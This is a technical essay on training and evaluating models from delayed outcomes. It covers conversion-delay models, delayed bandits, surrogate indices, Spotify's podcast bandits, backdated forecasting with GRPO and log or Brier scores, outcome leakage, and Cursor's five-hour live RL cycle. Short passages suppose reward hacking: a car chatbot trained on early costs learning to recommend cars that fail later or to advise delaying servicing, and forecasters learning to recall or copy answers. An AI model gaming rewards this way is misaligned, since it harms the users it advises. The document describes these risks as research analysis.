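Suppose p is 0.10, the mean delay is ten days and five days have passed. Of 1,000 clicks, 100 will eventually lead to a purchase, but only 39 have done so. Of the 961 clicks without a purchase, 61 will still lead to one, so each of the 961 has a 61 / 961 chance, or about 6.3%. A developer who counted all 961 as failures would put the conversion rate at 3.9% instead of 10%.

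Training adjusts both models to make the recorded data as likely as possible. An unresolved click lowers p by only a fraction as much as a click that has certainly failed, and the formula determines that fraction.

| Days since the click | Purchases so far per 1,000 clicks | Chance that an unresolved click will still lead to a purchase | Push on p, compared with a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
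| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 39 | 6.3% | 37% |
| 10 | 63 | 3.9% | 61% |
| 30 | 95 | 0.6% | 94% |

If a click has not yet led to a conversion, it has no effect on training when it is brand-new and counts almost as a failure when it is a month old. After training, the developer discards the delay model and uses only p, the predicted probability of conversion.

The method needs some clicks old enough to show how long purchases can take, as well as recent ones. If p is 0.10 and the mean delay is ten days, 0.95% of clicks lead to a purchase within a day. If p is 0.20 and the mean delay is twenty days, 0.98% do. A day's data can hardly distinguish these two cases, although the second kind of advertisement is worth twice as much as the first.

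A single exponential curve also underestimates how many purchases arrive late. If 58.7% of purchases arrive on the first day, it implies that only 0.2% are still to come after a week, but later purchases in the Criteo records were spread out so evenly that the true share must have been far higher. Letting the mean delay vary with the advertisement and the customer helps, because a mixture of fast and slow curves has a longer tail. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead estimates the delay distribution from the data, and it predicted conversions better than the exponential version on a real dataset.

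### What delay costs in theory

An advertiser has to predict conversions and also choose which advertisement to show while earlier results are still outstanding. Joulani and colleagues proved two bounds for this situation, using a different way of handling the delay for each. The delay's effect on the bound is additive when the odds are fixed and multiplicative against an adversary.

Under fixed odds, one result for an advertisement is as informative as any other result for the same advertisement. The algorithm keeps a queue of results for each option and feeds them to an ordinary bandit method, which runs as if there were no delay. When the bandit method asks for an option whose queue is empty, the algorithm keeps showing that option until a result arrives. The expected regret is then at most

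regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × E[Gᵢ]

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for option i that are outstanding at any one time.

An additive loss can still be large. A site that shows a million advertisements a day and waits ten days for each result has ten million results outstanding. If the worse of two advertisements earns one fewer purchase per thousand showings, the added loss can reach 10,000 purchases.

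When an adversary sets the payoffs, they may change between rounds, so one result can't stand in for another. The algorithm therefore runs several copies of the bandit method, and each copy waits for its own result before it chooses again. With G results outstanding, there are G + 1 copies, each learning from only a fraction of the rounds. If a method's regret normally grows with the square root of the number of rounds, this multiplies its regret bound by √(G + 1), so 99 outstanding results make the bound ten times as large. Joulani and colleagues believed this contrast between the two settings was real but had no matching lower bounds for bandits.

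The additive result also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Purchases violate this assumption because advertisers see a sale when it happens but record a non-sale only when they stop waiting. Advertisers can satisfy the assumption by holding back every result for the full 30 days, but they then lose the early information that Chapelle's model uses. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) instead builds a bandit on Chapelle's framework, though Pike-Burke and colleagues point out that it requires knowing the full delay distribution.

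Pike-Burke and colleagues studied the harder case in which rewards arrive pooled, with no record of which action earned them. Their algorithm shows one advertisement for a long stretch, so that most of the sales arriving during that stretch come from it. Some sales from the previous advertisement still arrive at the start, and some from the current one arrive after the stretch ends. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected error in the average for a first stretch is at most the mean delay divided by the length of the stretch. With a mean delay of 50 rounds, a stretch of 5,000 rounds keeps this expected error within 0.01. After each phase of testing, the algorithm drops options that are clearly worse and tests the rest in longer stretches. One version also discards the results from a buffer period between phases.

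Pike-Burke and colleagues tested this method on two options with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 over 250,000 rounds. Its regret was larger than that of a learner that knew which action had earned each reward, by a factor that settled to a constant. The method works only because the learner controls the schedule of choices. They call the credit assignment problem "hopeless" for a learner that watches somebody else's choices without further information.

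### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

A bandit algorithm that uses only final results learns nothing until the first one arrives, however many advertisements it shows. Many companies therefore use surrogates, early measurements that predict a later outcome. Doctors do the same when they judge a cancer drug by tumour size rather than waiting to see how long patients live.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of a late outcome. An analyst fits a model to old records that contain both, so that it predicts the late outcome from the early measurements. In a new experiment, the analyst collects only the early measurements and compares the predicted outcomes of the two groups. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment rates from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect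 on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

This gives the right answer under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out. Hidden differences between people must not influence who gets which treatment, which random assignment ensures. The relation between early measurements and late outcome must be the same in the old records and the new experiment. The most demanding assumption is surrogacy:

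Y ⊥ A | S, X

Here Y is the late outcome, A is the treatment, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what the analyst knew about each person beforehand. The formula means that once the analyst knows S and X, learning which treatment a person received gives no further information about Y.

An invented example shows how a surrogate index can fail. In a subscription app's old records, 60% of people who open the app often in their first week are still subscribers a year later, compared with 30% of everyone else. The company tests daily notifications, and the share of frequent users rises from 40% to 50%. The index predicts that retention will rise from 42% to 45%. But the notifications also annoy people, which lowers everyone's chance of staying by six percentage points, however often they open the app. Retention falls to 39%. The index didn't capture the harm because the annoyance lowered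 retention without reducing how often people opened the app in their first week.

The prediction can fail even if nobody is annoyed. People with more free time may both open the app often and keep their subscriptions, without opening the app having any effect on retention. Notifications would then raise the early number and leave retention at 42%. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses both kinds of failure and uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

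Early results sometimes reverse. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives examples collected for a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

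The experts nevertheless thought reversals were rare outside a few areas such as content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome itself. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that teams chose to continue, and teams usually stop tests with very large effects early. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

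*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used data from A/B tests at Netflix, which are experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a product. It compared predictions from 14 days of data with actual results after 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only between 65% and 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching. The second figure matters more to a company looking for improvements, because high overall agreement is easy to reach if most changes have no clear effect.

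Training directly on an early measurement can work much worse than using it to predict the long-term outcome. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index, which makes such a prediction, gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. A targeting rule trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform existing practice. Early revenue can be misleading because a discount reduces revenue in the month a customer receives it, even if it keeps that customer for years.

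### Spotify's podcast recommendations

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, which it measures over about two months. A new show doesn't have two months of data yet, so *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to predict the two-month result and update that prediction every day as listening data comes in.

They defined the reward as the number of days on which a person returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it. Each listener produces a row of 59 ones and zeros, one for each day, which fills in as time passes. The system starts with a belief about the average row for a new show, based on 200 older shows. This belief includes how much shows differ from one another, how much individual listeners differ, and how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on another. With a normal distribution for each of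 these, every new day of data updates the belief through a standard formula:

new estimate = old estimate + (covariance of early and late listening ÷ variance of the early average) × (early average − expected early average)

This is the version for one early measurement. The full method uses the same formula with matrices covering all the days observed so far.

In an invented example, the average listener returns to a typical show on 1.5 days in the first week and 3.5 days over the full period. Across shows, these averages have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 days and a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.6. A new show's first 100 listeners return on an average of 2.2 days in the first week, which is 0.7 above the typical show. First-week returns vary between listeners with a standard deviation of 2 days, so the variance of the early average is 0.5² + 2²/100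 = 0.29. The estimate for the full period rises by 0.6 / 0.29 × 0.7, from 3.5 days to about 4.9, and its standard deviation falls from 1.5 days to 1.0. If the same early average came from only four listeners, the estimate would rise to 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

The system chooses shows by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each show from a probability distribution over that show's estimated value, then recommends the show with the highest number. If one show is estimated at 4.9 ± 1.0 and another at 3.8 ± 1.4, it would recommend the second about a quarter of the time. Shows with uncertain estimates therefore keep getting some listeners, so the system can collect data to check whether a low estimate was right.

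McDonald and colleagues tested the method by replaying real listening records from a dataset of 8.77 million. Eight days of listening explained half of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95% of it. They ran the bandit for 180 simulated days with 200 new shows and compared it with three alternatives. A version that waited for complete results had no feedback to guide its choices for the first 60 days. A version that used only whether listeners came back on the second day did well for about a month, then settled on a few shows that were not the best. The third alternative was a hypothetical system that saw all 59 days of results at once, and the method using partial results performed closer to it than to either of the other two.

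A 2025 follow-up with the same short title, by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, adds a theorem and a test on real users. The theorem measures how much information the partial results contain about a show's true average, beyond what the completed results already give. Apart from a small rounding error, the bound on regret is then

bound with late results only × e^(−value of partial results)

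If partial results are useless, the value is 0 and the bound doesn't change. A value of 1 cuts the bound to 37% of its original size. The benefit depends on good historical data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the starting belief with an uninformative one, the method did about as badly as waiting for complete results.

The A/B test ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. Both groups saw podcasts ranked by the chance that a user would try the show, multiplied by the number of days they would then be expected to listen. In the comparison group, the estimate of listening days came only from listeners who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and new shows got a default value. The other group's rankings used partial results instead of waiting the full 60 days. In that group, recommendations for recently released shows were nearly 30% more likely to lead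 to a first listen, and each recommendation led, on average, to over 50% more listening in the next 60 days. Across all shows, active days rose by 7%, although slightly fewer recommendations led to a first listen.

This version ranked shows by its best estimates and didn't deliberately explore, so the test supports the prediction method rather than the full bandit algorithm. After further tests, Spotify put it into production for podcast recommendations.

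### Applying this to language-model answers

Once earlier buyers have completed a year, a chatbot developer can use partial evidence to give the March answer a provisional reward. A delay model for faults would raise that reward a little after each month without trouble, instead of only when the car passes its June inspection.

Spotify, however, has many results for each item in its catalogue. The shows in its dataset had between 2,400 and 295,000 listeners each, with a median of 5,800. A language model may never write the same answer twice, so the developer can't form a belief about an answer by averaging that answer's own results. The belief has to come from features the answer shares with others, such as the car it recommends or the reasons it gives. The developer could group answers by recommended car and treat the cars as a catalogue, but this would ignore the rest of the answer and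 whether the car suited the buyer.

These methods are better suited to comparing whole versions of a chatbot. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they change a language model or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. A company can give each version to thousands of users, predict a six-month outcome from the first week, and launch the version with the better prediction. However, it can't learn from this comparison which answers to reinforce within that version. Learning from pooled results is less practical. If the average delay is a year, the simple bound from Pike-Burke and colleagues would require showing one version for ten years to keep the error within a tenth of the reward range.

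A recommender also has limited ways to exploit a surrogate, because it can favour shows that do well in the first week but can't rewrite them. Even so, Sigerson and colleagues describe how people at a platform might notice that activity at seven days predicts activity at sixty, and then send users a notification every seven days. Activity at seven days rises, but the reason it predicted activity at sixty no longer holds. A language model has more ways to exploit a surrogate, because it can change every word of its answer. If a developer trains the car chatbot on costs from the first three months, it could learn to recommend cars that tend to break down in the fourth, or to advise buyers to put off servicing until then.

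## Forecasting models trained on events that have since been decided

Backdating means training a model on past questions that events have since settled, while showing it only what people knew at the time. This is possible because a language model learns from text that stops at some date. If the text stops in June 2024, for example, the model has not learned who won that November's American presidential election. A developer can show it the news up to October, ask for each candidate's chances and score the answer immediately, because the result is already known.

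Developers who train a forecasting model on events that have since been decided already know the outcomes, so they don't have to predict late results from early ones, as advertisers do. The training data isn't stale either, because the current version of the model writes each forecast and gets its reward minutes later. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) reject the alternative, asking about next month's events and waiting for the outcomes, as too slow for training.

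### From old news to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used backdating to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The method has five steps, and the first three happen before training starts:

1. The researchers pick a cutoff date and collect English-language news articles that publishers dated before it. They leave out articles with missing or ambiguous dates.
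2. An automated pipeline uses only those articles to write a yes-or-no question about something due to be settled after the cutoff.
3. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later sources and looks up what happened. It never sees a forecast, and training doesn't change it. The researchers discard any question it can't settle with high confidence.
4. The model in training reads the early articles and the question, reasons about them and gives a probability. It does this four times.
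5. Each forecast earns a reward called the log score. The update compares the four rewards as GRPO does, by subtracting their average, but does not divide by their standard deviation.

If p is the forecast probability of "yes", the log score is

ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

A forecast of 0.9 earns −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0.

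The 5,120 training questions have cutoff dates between July 2024 and January 2025. The researchers tested the model on 500 questions they had generated in the same way and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, all dated from February 2025 onwards. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins by probability and averaged the gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened.

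| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | Calibration error, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

After training, Qwen3-32B beat a model seven times its size. But before training, it did barely better on Metaculus questions than a constant forecast of 50%, and its log score was worse (−0.721 against −0.693). Overconfidence accounted for much of the error that training corrected.

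The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers this kind of data generation, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. It has published the trained model and the questions, which lets others check the work.

### One outcome for four forecasts

The log score and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so a forecaster maximizes its average reward by reporting the true probability. On a single event, however, a wrong forecast can still receive a higher reward than the true probability. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and the model's four forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The "push" in this table is each forecast's reward minus the average reward of the four.

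| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Push if it happens | Push if it does not | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. In the seven cases out of ten where it happens, the update makes the overconfident forecast of 0.9 more likely and the correct forecast of 0.7 less likely. In the other three, the update shifts the model away from 0.9 about four times as strongly. Over many such events, the average update favours 0.7.

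Comparing forecasts of the same event, which Turtel and colleagues say reduces the noise from its outcome, removes only part of that noise. An unlikely outcome lowers all four rewards, and subtracting the average removes this shared drop. But the outcome also determines which of the four forecasts scores highest, and subtraction can't remove that effect because all four are scored against the same outcome. Sampling 400 forecasts of the event wouldn't help either. For an 80% chance of telling 0.7 from 0.9 at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 130 decided events with the same true chance, and telling 0.7 from 0.8 would take about 600. No event repeats 600 times, so the model has to learn from different questions that call for similar judgement.

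Standard GRPO makes things worse by dividing each push by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this is 0.15 if the event happens and 0.52 if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the rare, heavy penalty much more than the frequent, small gain. The average push becomes +0.44 for the forecast of 0.9 and −0.09 for 0.7. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derived the general rule for large groups of forecasts. Dividing by the standard deviation trains the model towards a distorted probability, which for a yes-or-no question is

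(q / σ_yes) ÷ [q / σ_yes + (1 − q) / σ_no]

where q is the true chance and each σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. With the example's numbers, the target moves from 0.7 to 0.89. Subtracting the average alone leaves the target where it should be.

The distortion also appears in practice. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, including forecasts of 0% for events that were merely unlikely. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues found that the division steadily worsened Brier and log scores during training but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

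Removing the division may not be enough. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that training on a proper score such as the Brier score can degrade calibration, even though the true probability is the best answer in theory. The choice of score also matters, because a Brier penalty never exceeds 1 while the log score has no lower limit. Turtel and colleagues therefore confined forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the worst log-score reward at −6.9.

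### Other forecasters trained on outcomes

In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues used outcomes more indirectly, only to select training examples. According to Turtel and colleagues in *Future-as-Label*, Halawi's team had a model write several chains of reasoning about each question, kept those that led to good Brier scores and trained the model to imitate them.

Turtel and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score itself as the reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, and later added 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later questions, the best version combined seven forecasts and reached a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. The market prices were clearly the most accurate, but the model's forecasts contained some information that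 the prices did not reflect. In a simulation, the model spent $433 on one-share bets and made a profit of $52, almost all of it on questions where the market price implied a chance between 40% and 60%.

Careless reasoning gets the right answer to yes-or-no questions half the time, which is a drawback when training on them. Chandak and colleagues therefore used about 248,000 news articles to generate 52,183 open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model gives an answer and the probability q that it is right. The reward, a version of the Brier score, is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

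This score is proper, but it gives little reward for guessing on hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, honestly reporting q = 0.1 scores 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 on average, while reporting q = 0 scores 0. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Chandak and colleagues then added one point for every correct answer, which raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The added point doesn't depend on q, so reporting q honestly still gives the highest expected reward. Their trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score on 302 later questions than the open model gpt-oss-120b.

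The forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 backdated questions and reported the results in a guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). It tried both scores as rewards and found that training was more stable with the Brier score. On a Metaculus scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison. This means the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%.

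On the same scale, a forecaster who answered every question with 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would score 22.3. Knowing how seldom things happen therefore helps a lot, and Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that outcome rewards may teach a model little more than such base rates. A model that has learned only base rates can still be well calibrated. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who assigns each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which one it will be. *Future-as-Label* does not compare its model with a constant base rate, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from learning one.

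In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event at several dates before it was decided. The 1,028 events gave 3,965 forecasting tasks. The researchers used a form of the Brier score that adds up the errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a version that saw each event at only one date. The advantage over that version was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The extra dates gave the model more situations to learn from but no more outcomes, so a chance result in one event still affected the scores of all its forecasts.

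Ye and colleagues then tested searching and judging separately. They gave other models the articles that the agent had found before and after training, and forecasts based on the set found after training were better by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read identical articles, the trained one was better by about 0.06, and it was still better by 0.035 when neither had any articles. So more than half of the improvement in judgement did not depend on news about the event, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned better base rates and more suitable levels of confidence.

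Searching again makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit. A version of the agent that kept a notebook from one date to the next did slightly worse than the version without one. According to Ye and colleagues, this is probably because each date's reward went only to that date's forecast, so a note written in January was not rewarded for improving the forecast in February.

A second project also trained the model's search. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that training on more than 2,100 decided Polymarket questions improved calibration by 30–40% and cut searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. On 265 questions, the model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. On the usual scale for yes-or-no questions, forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than both.

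All of these models trained on past events. Han and colleagues instead trained three small models on live questions for eight days, with a system that waits a day for each outcome. They then tested all nine daily versions of each model on the same 500 new questions, and accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from one version to the next. They also describe Echo, a system from the company UniPat AI, which forecasts live events but takes its reward from a rubric for the forecasting process instead of the outcome.

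Live training is slow. At 500 questions a day, with about a third lost because no outcome was available in time, eight days would yield some 2,600 usable questions, half as many as *Future-as-Label* had before training began. The advantage is that outcomes can't leak because they don't exist yet. However, the agents could look up betting odds while searching, so they may have partly learned to find the odds and repeat them.

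### Answers that leak into the past

Backdating works only if the model has no access to the outcome. Otherwise, training rewards confident forecasts based on recall and teaches the model to recall outcomes instead of predicting them. The outcome can leak through the question, the search engine, data the model has memorized, or other training questions.

Paleka and colleagues show how the choice of question can give away the answer. Suppose a 2025 test uses only resolved questions, including one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died, and a forecaster who knows the test date can deduce that the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. The remedy is to use only questions whose answers would be known by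 the test date, whichever way they turned out.

Questions written from later news have a similar weakness, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. Paleka and colleagues found a dataset with a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. *Future-as-Label* avoids the worst of this bias by writing its questions from articles published before the events. It may still lose some "no" answers that went unreported, because it discards events that later sources don't settle.

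Chandak and colleagues wrote each question from the article that reported its answer. More than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer word for word, for example in the background notes. Training on the uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the prompt. They used a second model to rewrite the passages that revealed the answer, and a text search to remove the questions that still contained it.

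Searching the web for old news can also leak later information, because publishers update pages without changing the date and search engines rank old pages by what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American electoral procedure, an association that dates from the Capitol riot of 2021. Frozen archives are safer. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites, stopping a month before each event was decided. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models a tool for reading old revisions of Wikipedia.

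The model's own memory is harder to check. Developers publish cutoff dates as a guide for users, and Paleka and colleagues advise treating only a model's release date as a firm limit on what it could know. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When the researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that officials had announced only on 8 November. The researchers acknowledge that it may have guessed the date.

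*Future-as-Label*'s training events were supposed to fall after Qwen3's cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. When prompted for one, the models usually output October 2023 or June 2024, and their developer released them in April 2025. All the training questions and the earliest test questions are dated before that release, so Qwen3-32B's training data may have included some of the outcomes. The larger Qwen3 model's data probably could have included them too, so the comparison between the two is more trustworthy than either score alone. *AlphaBet* is less exposed to this problem because its training events came after its model's release in July 2025, and its test events came later still.

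One training question can also give away the answer to another. A model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to learn the future and overfit severely. Paleka and colleagues object that date order teaches only short-range forecasting, because by the time the model reaches a question about June, it has already learned what happened in May. Chandak and colleagues compared date order with random order and noticed no real difference. That is mildly reassuring, but the best safeguard is to test the finished model on events that were still undecided during training, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

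### Questions that are still open

A backdated training question can't have a horizon longer than the time since the model's cutoff, so a cutoff eighteen months ago limits the horizon to eighteen months. The questions in *Future-as-Label* had horizons of days to several weeks. A question about 2040 can't be used for training yet because its outcome isn't known.

Even so, a developer can check whether forecasts about distant events contradict one another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built tests from ten rules of probability. The simplest is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another is that the chance of A and B together must equal the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If the forecaster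 gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, this is

−2 × ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 would give zero only if the second rose to 0.5. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, the researchers' limit for passing, and 0.5 and 0.7 give 0.04.

Forecasters that broke consistency rules less often tended to have better Brier scores on events that had since been decided, and for some rules the correlation exceeded 0.9. Consistency is therefore a useful, fast signal for comparing forecasters. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

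Consistency is much less promising as a reward. A forecaster that adjusted its answers until related forecasts agreed became more consistent on the rules it was adjusting for but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. This makes sense, because a model that gives 50% to every event and to its opposite passes the simplest check perfectly.

Training on outcomes may also improve consistency, but the size of the effect is unclear. Chandak and colleagues' paper reports a 44% improvement on the trading measure for long-term questions. The team's post about the model, *OpenForecaster*, reports an overall improvement of only 15%, and its table shows that the model became 46% worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1.

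### Actions that nobody took

Elections and court cases turn out the same way whatever the model forecasts, so one result can score all four forecasts. The car chatbot's developer could also backdate some questions, such as whether a particular hatchback would need a major repair within a year, and answer them from old service records. But the chatbot has to choose between a hatchback and a saloon, and no buyer's records show how both would have turned out.

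The developer could ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each car. In Paleka and colleagues' consistency tests, a conditional question may resolve to "None". Likewise, the question about the saloon would get no verdict if the buyer took the hatchback. Across thousands of buyers, both kinds of question would get plenty of verdicts, but from different people.

Suppose the two cars are equally reliable. Gentle drivers need a major repair in 10% of years and rough drivers in 30%, whichever car they own. If 80% of hatchback buyers but only 20% of saloon buyers drive gently, then 14% of the hatchbacks and 26% of the saloons will need a major repair in a given year. If the records don't include how people drive, a forecaster gets its best score by predicting 14% and 26%. A chatbot that relied on those forecasts would recommend the hatchback to everyone, which wouldn't reduce anyone's repairs.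 A better scoring rule wouldn't help, because both forecasts are correct for the people who chose each car.

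## A coding assistant retrained every few hours on what users did next

Old records can't be used to score advice that nobody followed, but a busy product generates new records all day. Cursor is a programming tool in which an AI agent reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. (SpaceX has since renamed it Grok Build; see Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, 2026.) The company behind it trains its own model, Composer, mostly on simulated coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe further training on live requests. They wanted real users because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

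### The five-hour cycle

Cursor records what users do after each answer from the current version of Composer and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, and then tests the new version. The tests include CursorBench, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the new version does not do significantly worse, Cursor releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day.

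Cursor ran an A/B test of this training on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for a response. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, how many people took part or how large the margins of error were.

A test on a product with this much traffic can detect small effects. If 80% of edits normally persisted, detecting a 2.28% relative improvement would take about 7,300 independent edits per version, at the same power and significance level as in the car example. The test's measure is a bigger concern than its size. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so better edit persistence may show only that training improved what it rewarded, and it does not show that the code had fewer bugs.

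### Why the cycle is short

Most interactions are brief, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor can therefore train on data that comes entirely or almost entirely from the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues say that even fresh data from users is noisy enough to require large batches. Data from older versions would make learning harder still and increase the risk of overoptimization.

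Suppose users' reactions favour shorter explanations than the five paragraphs Composer writes. After a few updates, the model explains its edits in two sentences. Stale data from the five-paragraph version would still favour shorter explanations, while fresh data would include complaints from users who no longer understand the edits.

Data goes stale only when the model is updated, so the developer of the car chatbot could keep a year's verdicts fresh by leaving the model unchanged until they arrived. Cursor's users react so quickly that the company hardly has to choose between fresh data and frequent updates.

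Simulated training has a milder version of the problem. Some attempts at a coding task take much longer than others, and developers keep updating the model rather than let expensive chips sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the tokens used to train that model were on average five versions old. Cursor's research team reduces the lag by loading new weights mid-attempt, so a newer version writes the later tokens. *GLM-5* (2026) describes clipping the probability ratio token by token instead.

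### How stale the data can be

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, tested much longer lags. They stored a model's answers to mathematics problems, updated the model 256 times, and then trained it on those answers. They repeated this throughout training with six models and compared the results with training on answers at most three updates old.

With GRPO, accuracy fell on all six models. GRPO normally clips updates, which means it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than about 20% since the model wrote it, and stops discouraging a token once its probability has fallen by that much. When Zheng and colleagues removed this limit, the model at first learned much better from the old answers, sometimes as well as from fresh ones, but its performance later collapsed. The old answers evidently still contained useful information, but clipping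 discarded some of it. The clipped tokens tended to be ones the model had been unsure about, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often begin a new step of reasoning.

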